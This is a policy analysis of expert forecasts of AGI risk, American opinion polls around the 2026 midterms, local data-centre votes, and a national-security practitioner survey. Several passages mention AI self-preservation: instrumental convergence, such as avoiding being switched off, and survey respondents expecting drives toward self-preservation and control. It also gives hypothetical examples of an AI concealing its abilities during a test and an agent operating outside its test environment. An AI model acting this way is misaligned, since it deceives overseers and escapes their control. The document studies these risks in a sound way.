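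Experts also disagree about what will happen once AI systems do most AI research. Progress might speed up so much that years of it take months, or it might still have to wait for hardware, data or long experiments. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), researchers showed hypothetical test results to eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters and asked what would follow. METR describes significant disagreement about what such results imply, so better tests alone may not lead experts to agree.

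More discussion may not resolve disagreements about the risks. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed substantially after months of structured debate.

The heads of AI companies disagree with the expert panel more than most of its members disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of these leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Company leaders see unreleased systems, so they may know something the panel does not. But they also raise money on the promise of those systems, so some critics dismiss their forecasts as hype.

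### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which run from below 0.01 percent for LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is listed at 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25 percent. The list comes from secondary sources and combines estimates of different outcomes. Some people meant extinction, while others included any permanent loss of human control.

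Lists like this show how far apart the extremes are, but not how many people hold each view. AI Impacts' survey is better for that. Respondents gave the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reproduces this wording from the 2023 round. The median was 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent by December 2024.

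The median doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few people moving from 5 to 10 percent can double the median. The distribution in the 2024 round is more informative. About half of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and about a quarter gave at least 25 percent.

The 10 percent figure also appears elsewhere with different meanings. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years without further safeguards. They counted anything that killed more than a million people or cost over $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, agreed with the BBC that a 10 percent chance of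 AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. The estimate from researchers in AI Impacts' survey had no deadline. A politician who heard these three numbers could easily think experts agree on a 10 percent risk of extinction.

Averages of expert forecasts leave out the experts who decline to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

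Estimates in words are even harder to compare. In September 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts him at 46 percent, but "meaningful risk" could mean 5 percent or 50, so it is unclear whether his estimate has risen, even though the warning sounds more urgent than before.

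Experts who give a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe do not always make it their main worry. Portfolio describes another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their chief concern when they could answer in their own words. The samples differ, but voters also express concern about the danger without making it a priority. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 83 percent thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. It would be surprising if voters put the danger first when even AI researchers put it below misinformation.

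### What Field's survey adds

Field's results help explain why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About a tenth replied, and about two-thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

Among his respondents, 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. However, 51 percent expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. While 43 percent thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, more than three-quarters said that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks, so at least a fifth must have held both views.

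Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. In his results table, 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. In his abstract, Field writes that just 21 percent had heard of it, which conflicts with the table, but by either figure most did not know the idea. A third knew at most the name of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

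The least worried experts were also the least familiar with these ideas. Field takes this to suggest that better explanations would help. They might, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which could explain the correlation. An expert may also have considered whether a machine would resist being switched off without knowing the term safety researchers use for it. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so gaps in knowledge could help explain either group's views.

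The survey's sample is small for comparing groups. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship programme he belonged to. Every average he reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. Their answers differ greatly from everyone else's, but another seven safety researchers could have given noticeably different averages.

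### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

The safety leaders gave a median probability of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A high figure was almost guaranteed, because people seldom choose a career in preventing a catastrophe they think will not happen. Those who expect AGI soon are also more likely to think the work is urgent. Still, the safety leaders have spent longer on the question than almost anyone else, and this selection bias does not show that their arguments are wrong.

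General AI researchers have the opposite weakness, since many build AI systems without having studied what might happen if those systems became much more capable than people. They may also have professional reasons to think well of their field. AI Impacts expects its survey to under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

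Only about 10 percent of the people AI Impacts invited responded, which can distort the results even if the invitations went to the right people. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried about extinction. If a fifth of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others reply, 60 of the 130 respondents will be worried, which is 46 percent instead of 30. Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but worried people within each group may still have been more likely to reply.

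Superforecasters avoid some of these problems, since few of them have careers that depend on AI being dangerous or safe. But they built their track records on questions that resolved within a few years, and no one has a track record of predicting AGI. Security officials have also made forecasts. They have access to different information and are used to planning for bad outcomes in their work.

Ignoring the safety leaders' forecasts would therefore change the expected date of AGI a lot but would not make the danger negligible. The general researchers' median estimate of the danger is still 10 percent, and they have no obvious professional reason to exaggerate it.

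### Whether disagreement is a reason to wait

A legislator can reasonably wait for the experts to agree if better evidence is likely to arrive before she has to act and delay would do little harm. Neither condition is certain to hold for AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that the experts may keep disagreeing until events show who is right, and on the shortest timelines that would leave little time to pass a law, let alone hire the staff to enforce it.

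Nor does she need to know who is right in order to act. According to the expected-loss argument, a policy is worth its cost if:

probability of catastrophe × share of that probability the policy removes × size of the loss > cost of the policy

Suppose that a programme of testing and emergency planning costs $20 billion and would remove one-hundredth of the danger, and that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, very roughly a year of the world's economic output. These numbers are invented. The programme breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent. Its expected benefit is $50 billion at the 5 percent that researchers gave in 2023, and $250 billion at the safety leaders' 25 percent. On these assumptions, both groups should support the programme even though their estimates differ by a factor of five.

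Even a legislator who mostly believes the sceptics might support it, and only one who is nearly sure they are right would refuse. If she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is zero and a 10 percent chance that it is 25 percent, her overall estimate is 2.5 percent.

But if the programme removes only a thousandth of the danger, it breaks even at a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, so the safety leaders should support it and the median researcher should not. The result therefore depends as much on how well the policy works as on how likely catastrophe is, and forecasters have mostly studied the likelihood of catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues note that decision-makers have often made little use of forecasts, partly because they cannot tell from a probability alone whether a given action would change it.

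Critics of the expected-loss argument object that the probabilities are too unstable to support it. Hinton himself said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" when he discussed his 10 percent, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). If a change of wording can move the same survey's date for automation by 56 years, a legislator has little reason to trust the difference between 2.5 percent, at which the programme is worth funding, and 0.25 percent, at which it is not. Sarma and colleagues, in their case against planning too heavily for short timelines, argue that when the possible loss is enormous, almost any probability above zero will justify almost any amount of spending.

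The policy could also make things worse. Early rules might drive out smaller companies and concentrate power in a few large ones, or block AI tools that defend against attacks. If a law is as likely to raise the danger by a hundredth as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however large the potential loss.

These are good objections to using the formula to justify expensive policies that only make sense if AGI is close. They are a much weaker defence of doing nothing, because the decision to wait also depends on a probability. Someone who rejects the $20 billion programme but accepts its other assumptions must think the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent, and they cannot be confident of that if nobody can estimate the chance. Governments already plan for an attack on Taiwan without agreeing on how likely one is. The probabilities in the researchers' surveys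 are also not tiny, and being unsure whether a 10 percent risk is really 3 percent or 30 is a different problem from being unsure whether a one-in-a-billion risk is really zero.

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems and tracking what those systems can do. Little of the money spent on these measures would be wasted if the forecasts were wrong. The case for strict safety requirements in the near term depends much more on short timelines, so doubts about the forecasts should matter more when deciding whether to impose them.

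AI researchers seem to divide in a similar way. Of those who answered AI Impacts' questions in December 2024, 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety. But when asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. Legislators could therefore have cited broad support among researchers for funding safety research, but not for slowing AI down.

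Opinion may have changed since the earlier survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between 34 percent and more than half does not measure how far opinion moved. If later surveys confirm this majority, politicians will find it harder to cite disagreement among experts as a reason to oppose a slowdown.

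## Opinion polls and the 2026 midterm vote

Elected politicians answer to voters, so they care less about what AI researchers want than about what their constituents want. American pollsters measured what voters wanted, and how strongly, in the autumn of 2026, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. The polls covered only Americans, so the results may not apply to Britain and the rest of Europe, which have different parties, different AI laws and few leading AI companies.

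### Concern about human survival

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults that the university published on 30 September, asked about AGI risk more directly than any other poll. Thirty-eight percent said they were very concerned about the possibility that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 35 percent said they were somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's headline combined these two groups as 73 percent. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent not concerned at all.

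The phrase "could potentially" includes even small probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can reasonably be somewhat concerned, and so can someone who puts it at one in two. A Politico poll from the same autumn, in which 63 percent said AI could destroy humanity, has the same weakness. These results therefore can't be compared with the 10 percent median that AI researchers gave when AI Impacts asked them for a probability.

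When Quinnipiac also made people choose between two dangers, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Misuse that could cause a catastrophe is part of AGI risk, but some of the 52 percent may have been thinking of fraud or surveillance. The 33 percent chose something close to loss of control. Many who chose misuse may fear loss of control nearly as much, so probably more than a third of people worry about it.

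Support for rules was even broader than concern. Eighty-six percent wanted to require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and only 9 percent were opposed. But people can want such standards for reasons that have little to do with extinction. In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and people who expect those companies to cut corners would also want outsiders to check their work.

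The AP-NORC poll shows a similar mix of motives. Americans rated protecting the country's workers about as highly as keeping AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was highly important. The Los Angeles Times also reports that about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. That gap is much smaller than on many American issues, but large enough that AI could become more partisan if leaders of either party campaign on it.

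Question wording strongly affects how many people seem to want a halt. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 percent of respondents said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down. In Politico's poll, 48 percent favoured a pause and 31 percent opposed one. People who would rather slow down than stop will choose the milder option if they have it, but may support a pause if the only alternative is to oppose it. Both results are consistent with about three-quarters of people wanting AI to develop more slowly and fewer than half wanting it to stop.

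### What people named as a priority

When pollsters let people name their own issues, few mention AI. Gallup regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). In September, 1 percent of Americans gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology", according to *Most Important Problem*, its running table of results. The table has no separate category for AI.

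That 1 percent could overstate or understate concern about AI. It may include people who complained about smartphones, and it would exclude anyone whose answer about AI and work the coders put under unemployment. In a sample of 1,000, it amounts to about ten people. Even if the coders had put as many AI answers in other categories as in this one, the total would be only 2 percent. But Gallup conducted its survey before Quinnipiac published its poll, so the figure may not reflect the latest warnings.

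Pew's open question was narrower. Between 6 and 12 July, it asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Pew Research Center (2026) lists every answer that at least 4 percent gave. The least common answers listed are taxes, foreign policy and Donald Trump, with 4 percent each. AI is not listed, so fewer than 4 percent named it. Some voters might have answered differently closer to the election, however.

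Gallup also asked voters before the election to rate 11 issues. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led the ratings. Her summary does not mention AI, which could mean that voters rated it low or that it was not on the list, so these ratings are not good evidence of how much AI matters to voters. She also reports that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most of the issues. Voters who are angry with the government may rate nearly every issue highly, which is another reason to be careful with ratings that don't make voters choose between issues.

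Americans also had other pressing concerns. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation* (Shepard, 2026) reports that economic problems again topped the list of very big problems for the country in a Pew survey of 5,103 adults in April 2026. The shares who called healthcare costs and the budget deficit very big problems had risen over the past year. Worry about AI could therefore grow without AI moving up the list, because worry about other problems was growing too.

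A poll on election day produced the same ranking. Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump’s 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 people by the firm J.L. Partners, in which a third of voters picked the cost of living or the economy and no other issue got more than 9 percent. This is independent support for a low figure for AI, but because AI could have received up to 9 percent, it does not confirm the 1 percent reported by the head of Cygnal, a Republican firm.

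Congressional staff had expected something like this in April, when Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Ninety-three percent chose inflation and the cost of living, 37 percent chose healthcare, and 6 percent chose AI or data centres, with Democrats and Republicans only two points apart. Whatever her own priorities, an aide who doesn't expect AI to be among voters' top three issues has little electoral reason to recommend that her boss spend time on an AI bill.

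### Crucial to 23 percent, first for 1 percent

Poll results from election day seem to contradict one another. CNN reported a large poll of midterm voters in which 23 percent called "AI and data centers" crucial to their vote and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The combined 56 percent matches the figure for data centres in NBC's exit poll, so the two networks may have been describing the same question in different words. But when Cygnal asked voters to choose what drove their vote, AI came last.

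| Poll | When in 2026 | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Say how concerned they were that AI could threaten human survival | 73 percent very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, via the Los Angeles Times | Before the midterms | Judge the speed of AI development | 64 percent "too fast" |
| Politico | Autumn | Say whether AI could destroy humanity | 63 percent yes |
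| Midterm voters, via CNN | November | Say how much "AI and data centers" mattered to their vote | 23 percent crucial, 33 percent a major factor |
| Pew Research Center | 6–12 July | Name one issue for candidates to discuss | Under 4 percent |
| Gallup | September | Name the country's most important problem | 1 percent for all computers and technology |
| J.L. Partners, via Yeni Şafak | 3 November | Pick the issue behind their vote | At most 9 percent |
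| Cygnal, via Mills | After the election | Choose what drove their vote | 1 percent |

Part of the explanation is that voters in the poll CNN reported could call more than one issue crucial. In the Associated Press survey that Boak and colleagues describe, more than half called government corruption crucial. AI and data centres, at 23 percent, were therefore well behind the leading issues even when voters did not have to choose between them.

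But this can't easily explain a fall to 1 percent. Suppose 230 of 1,000 voters call AI crucial, and each also calls four other issues crucial. If a pollster made them pick one of their five and they picked at random, 46 would pick AI, or 4.6 percent of all voters. A result of 1 percent means only ten did. Either these voters usually cared more about their other crucial issues, or many of them had not been thinking mainly about AI in the first place.

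Many respondents were probably thinking about data centres. "AI and data centers" is a double-barrelled survey item, which covers two subjects but allows only one answer. A farmer who fears that a data centre will drain his well and a programmer who fears superintelligence would both call it crucial. Buchanan's remark suggests that Cygnal then offered them "AI" alone, in which case the farmer would probably choose something else, perhaps the environment or his electricity bill. When people explained their views on data centres in the August survey that Talking Points Memo described, they mentioned the environment about twice as often as distrust of AI or its industry.

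The poll does not show how the 23 percent divides between these groups. A pollster could find out fairly cheaply by asking half of a sample about "AI" and the other half about "data centers". Until someone does, a campaigner who cites the 23 percent as the share of Americans who voted on AI risk claims far more than the question measured.

Cygnal's results also changed greatly with the question. In the webinar that Mills describes, Buchanan said that when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So people who had given AI almost no weight in choosing a candidate still wanted the government to act against the industry. The Democrats who won control of Congress can expect new AI rules to be popular, but have little reason to think that many of them would lose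 their seats for failing to pass any.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters voted directly on data centres in 41 local contests, and opponents of development won 40 of them. In those 40, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement that would also have covered other kinds of development, so they were not simply voting for a data centre.

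These contests were less of a national vote than the total suggests. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, 21 of the restrictive measures that passed were in Ohio, which therefore accounted for at least half of the 41 contests. Some measures banned data centres or suspended construction, while others only required approval or dealt with zoning. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has an interest in playing down a vote for regulation, but the concentration in Ohio is relevant regardless.

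Local contests also tend to happen where a project has already caused a dispute, so their voters are not a cross-section of the country. However, CBS News reports that large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community, both nationally and in every state with a closely fought Senate race. Opponents would therefore probably have won in many places that held no vote.

Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the webinar, said there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions. In the CBS exit polls, most self-identified Republicans did not want a data centre nearby, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

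Little of what Buchanan heard in focus groups concerned AGI. Participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Some were not persuaded when they heard that data centres support satellite navigation and Netflix, saying those services already worked well enough. Persily thought that wider anxiety about AI also shaped how people saw the buildings. If he is right, some fear of advanced AI may have influenced these votes, but nobody has measured how much.

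It is harder to say whether data centres changed the result of any election for Congress. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after a campaign in which data centres were an issue, and CBS News (2026) reports that people who opposed having one in their community voted for Brown. But Brown also led among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly, so many opponents of data centres would have voted for him anyway.

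A hypothetical example shows how such a result can mislead. Suppose 1,000 voters are split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and all of them vote for their own party whatever the candidates say about data centres. If 90 percent of the Democrats and 60 percent of the Republicans oppose data centres, the opponents will be 450 Democrats and 300 Republicans. An exit poll would then show the Democratic candidate winning 60 percent of the opponents, even though the issue changed no votes.

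Some politicians seem to have believed that opposition to data centres would change votes. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on several Democratic campaigns, told the webinar that two governors, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, had become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo took their shifts as a sign of growing public resistance, though he had not seen their private polling. He was also wary of treating the opposition as a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment.

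### Why fear for jobs was harder to vote on

Saad found that workers' fear of losing their jobs to technology has grown, but there is much less evidence that this fear affected how they voted. Mamo often heard the same fear from younger union members in Michigan, some of whom were afraid of spending years learning a trade, and going into debt to do so, only for AI to take the work. Persily said his Stanford students, including skilled programmers, had similar fears.

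When the webinar's moderator asked what policymakers could do for these workers, Mamo replied that there were not yet strong answers. He suggested training and perhaps rules on layoffs caused by AI, but admitted that it would be hard to prove that automation had caused a particular layoff. People who dislike a planned data centre can vote to stop it, but workers worried about AI have no particular reason to vote for a candidate who has no proposal to help them.

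In this respect, AGI risk is more like jobs than data centres. A town can refuse planning permission for a building, but it cannot stop a company from training a dangerous system somewhere else. Voters who fear loss of control have to rely on national politicians, but roughly 6 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll had no preference between the parties on AI. About 4 in 10 trusted neither party, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Even among Democrats and Republicans, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle the issue.

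Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but that disapproval helps Democrats only if voters believe the party would do better. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed, objected to Trump's opposition to regulation but did not expect Democrats to improve on it.

### How deep the concern goes

A person can give a pollster an opinion she formed seconds earlier and would not repeat a month later. The best check is to interview the same people repeatedly rather than draw separate samples. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of adults in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, but this does not prove that individuals' views were stable. The total would stay the same if a tenth of the country became more worried over the summer and another tenth became less worried.

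Some of the concern may also reflect a more general unhappiness. Mamo said the voters he met "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" to do with AI, but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. Few Americans were satisfied with the direction of the country after the midterms, according to Brenan (2026), *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours*. People in that mood may say they are worried about almost any large change that a pollster mentions. A pollster could test for this by asking the same respondents about other dangers, including some that experts consider minor, and checking whether they worry more about AI.

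These questions also don't measure what people would give up. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentions that AI development might slow down, but few respondents would feel that slowdown themselves. A harder test would be to ask whether they would accept higher prices, slower growth in their retirement savings or a Chinese lead in AI. AP-NORC asked about human control, economic growth and competition with China separately, so people could call all of them important without ranking them. If Anthony Downs was right that public interest fades once people learn what they must give up for a solution, polls that leave out personal sacrifices will overstate how much support a strict law would keep.

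Questions about what drove people's votes also miss everyone who did not vote. J.L. Partners estimated that changes in turnout produced 10 points of the 15-point swing to the Democrats since 2024, and voters switching sides produced the other 5. Thirty-five percent of Trump's 2024 voters stayed at home, compared with 22 percent of Kamala Harris's. The cost of living and disappointment with Trump are much more likely reasons than AI. But if anger about AI or a nearby data centre did keep some of them at home, pollsters would have to survey non-voters to detect it, because exit polls only cover people who voted.

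## Surveys of policy communities

Governments sometimes act on dangers that few voters have thought about, because officials and their advisers are convinced the dangers are real. If officials do little about AGI risk, they may not believe the forecasts, or they may believe them and still think other problems matter more. Surveys of the policy community ought to show which, but researchers have run few of them, mostly in the United States, and only one published so far seems to cover AGI in any detail.

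### When security practitioners expect AGI

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran that survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that 87 percent of the 111 respondents had served or were serving in the US government. The median length of service in that group was ten years. Nearly half had worked at the Department of Defense and a third in the Executive Office of the President. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

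The institute asked when "AGI-like" systems would appear, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Sixty-three percent of respondents expected them by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents thought AGI would never lead to it.

These dates are close to the AI safety leaders' median of 2033 and far earlier than the 2050 date from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which used a stricter definition. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. But the two forecasts they cite, from the AI Futures Project and from a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, give some of the earliest dates available.

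Some respondents had probably not thought hard about exact dates. The institute asked each respondent for the years by which AGI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving, and asked similar questions about superintelligence. Seventeen people gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10 percent date later than their 50 percent date. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept the middle date from these answers and discarded the other two.

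A minority rejected the question. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not useful ideas for making policy, and several suspected that companies define the terms to attract investment. But a large majority of these practitioners expected AGI within about ten years, so disbelief in short timelines cannot explain much of what this group does or fails to do.

### A one-in-three chance of losing control

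The institute also asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent. The answers varied widely, with the middle half between 15 and 75 percent.

The institute's own publicity has misreported this result. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), states that 33 percent of respondents expected a loss of control within ten years. In the full report, 33 percent is the median probability that respondents gave for that outcome. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although at least half of them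 put the probability at 33 percent or less.

It is also unclear what respondents thought they were predicting. The press release describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the full report describes the question without that condition. If respondents didn't see that condition, they could reasonably have counted an AI agent that operated outside its test environment for a weekend before engineers stopped it as being beyond human control.

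The answers about deaths suggest that many respondents had something less than a disaster in mind. When the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more, and 40 percent put it at 5 percent or more. A majority thought the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years was below 1 percent.

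Suppose a respondent gives a 33 percent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years and a 3 percent chance of the catastrophe by 2050. Even if she thinks only loss of control could cause the catastrophe, she must believe that at most about 9 percent of such losses (3 in 33) would kill that many people by then. She therefore expects most of them to be survivable, or perhaps fairly minor.

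These practitioners seem to agree with the safety leaders about when AGI will arrive, but not about how likely it is to cause human extinction. The safety leaders' median was 25 percent, and the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave 10 percent. Both figures also include permanent disempowerment and cover longer periods, which probably explains part of the gap.

### How much risk they would accept

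The institute's most prominent finding is that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they think society should accept. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked each respondent to estimate the chance that AI kills more than 10 million people, and to say how high a chance society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

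Respondents gave very different limits. Thirty-five percent would accept a risk of less than 1 percent, while 12 percent would accept 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The 61 percent combines the first two groups, which total 34 people, fewer than a third of all respondents. The nine are hard to classify, since someone who estimates the risk at 2 percent and would accept 4 percent could choose the same range both times. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most experts think the risk already exceeds their own limit, but only 45 percent of the 56 put the risk in a higher range.

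Even so, about 25 people with this kind of background think their country is running a greater risk of mass death than it should. But when the institute asked how to balance the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent of respondents chose a balanced approach, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. Only 12 percent wanted to prioritise safety strongly.

The benefits respondents expect from AI help explain this. More than half mentioned health when describing what AI could do for humanity, and about a third mentioned faster scientific discovery. Some expected cures for most diseases. Someone who believes that will see delaying AI as seriously harmful, even if they also think the present risk is too high.

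Respondents agreed more about which systems to avoid. Given four combinations of broad or narrow purpose and high or low autonomy, only 10 percent would prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the combination closest to AGI. About three-quarters thought testing and evaluation would be effective against catastrophic risks. Respondents had the least confidence in international coordination, although 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

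### Why they rank misuse first

Respondents ranked the top three threats AI poses to American national security. Seventy-two percent included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third with weaknesses in the security of AI systems, at 39 percent each.

This is weaker evidence than it appears for the claim that officials care less about AGI than about more familiar dangers. Misuse of very capable AI is part of AGI risk, and some of the 72 percent may have had it in mind. Gradually ceding agency is also only one form of losing control. When the institute asked about military uses of AI, the top concern, which 62 percent put in their top three, was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can manage.

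Misuse may rank first for at least two reasons. National security officials spend their careers thinking about adversaries, and existing offices, budgets and treaties already cover hostile states with new weapons. An AI system that no enemy controls does not fit so easily. The estimates of deaths suggest a second reason. Someone who thinks that most losses of control would be survivable has good reason to worry more about a terrorist with an engineered virus.

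All of these rankings compare AI dangers only with each other. None of the institute's published findings compares AI with terrorism, Russian aggression or a war over Taiwan, so they don't show where AGI risk ranks among the other issues officials deal with. Nearly all of these respondents could rank it first, or tenth.

### The gap between judgement and action

In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute, argue that the national security community already understands the danger fairly well but lacks the ability to make its institutions respond. They call this the "gap between judgment and action" and consider it the finding that underlies all the others.

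Many of the answers support them. Asked for the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent of respondents chose speed of response, 48 percent chose legal and regulatory frameworks and 38 percent chose coordination between government and companies. In written answers, respondents said that government has too few technical experts to check what AI companies tell it, and that it has no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign of lost control.

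For example, an intelligence analyst might find good evidence that an AI system concealed its abilities during a test. She and her supervisor might both believe it, but no office has the job of receiving such a report, and no rule sets how much evidence should trigger which response. The report could lead to no action even though everyone who read it took it seriously.

The foreword's argument still goes beyond the survey's evidence. The institute asked respondents for their opinions but not about what they or their agencies had done. Respondents also did not share a clear judgement that institutions could have acted on. They split 39 percent to 39 percent on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, and were divided on how to trade speed against safety.

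Their superiors may also have judged the risks differently. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If leaders believe this, they are acting on their own judgement when they speed up AI adoption, and the gap is partly between the practitioners who answered the survey and the people who set policy.

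In their written comments, respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI, which also casts doubt on the foreword. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said that colleagues "think they have time to act, react, and plan". If they are right, the wider community has not reached the judgement that Shanahan and Reiner attribute to it, and disbelief is a large part of the explanation.

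The respondents may be AI specialists who foresee risks that their colleagues don't, or they may misjudge what their colleagues privately think. If many officials are worried and each assumes that the others are not, all of them will describe a complacent community and few will speak up, much as the theory of nondecision-making predicts. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities because it did not include a cross-section of the colleagues its respondents described.

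### Who answered, and when

The institute found respondents through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as a convenience sample that does not represent any larger population, and warn that it probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. Ninety-three percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way, and 85 percent dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs.

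Even among the people invited to take the survey, the share who expected AGI by 2032 is uncertain. If 63 percent of the 111 respondents expected it, that is about 70 people. The share among all 350 people invited would be 20 percent if none of the other 239 agreed, and 88 percent if all 239 did. The true share is very unlikely to be at either extreme, but the survey doesn't show where in between it lies.

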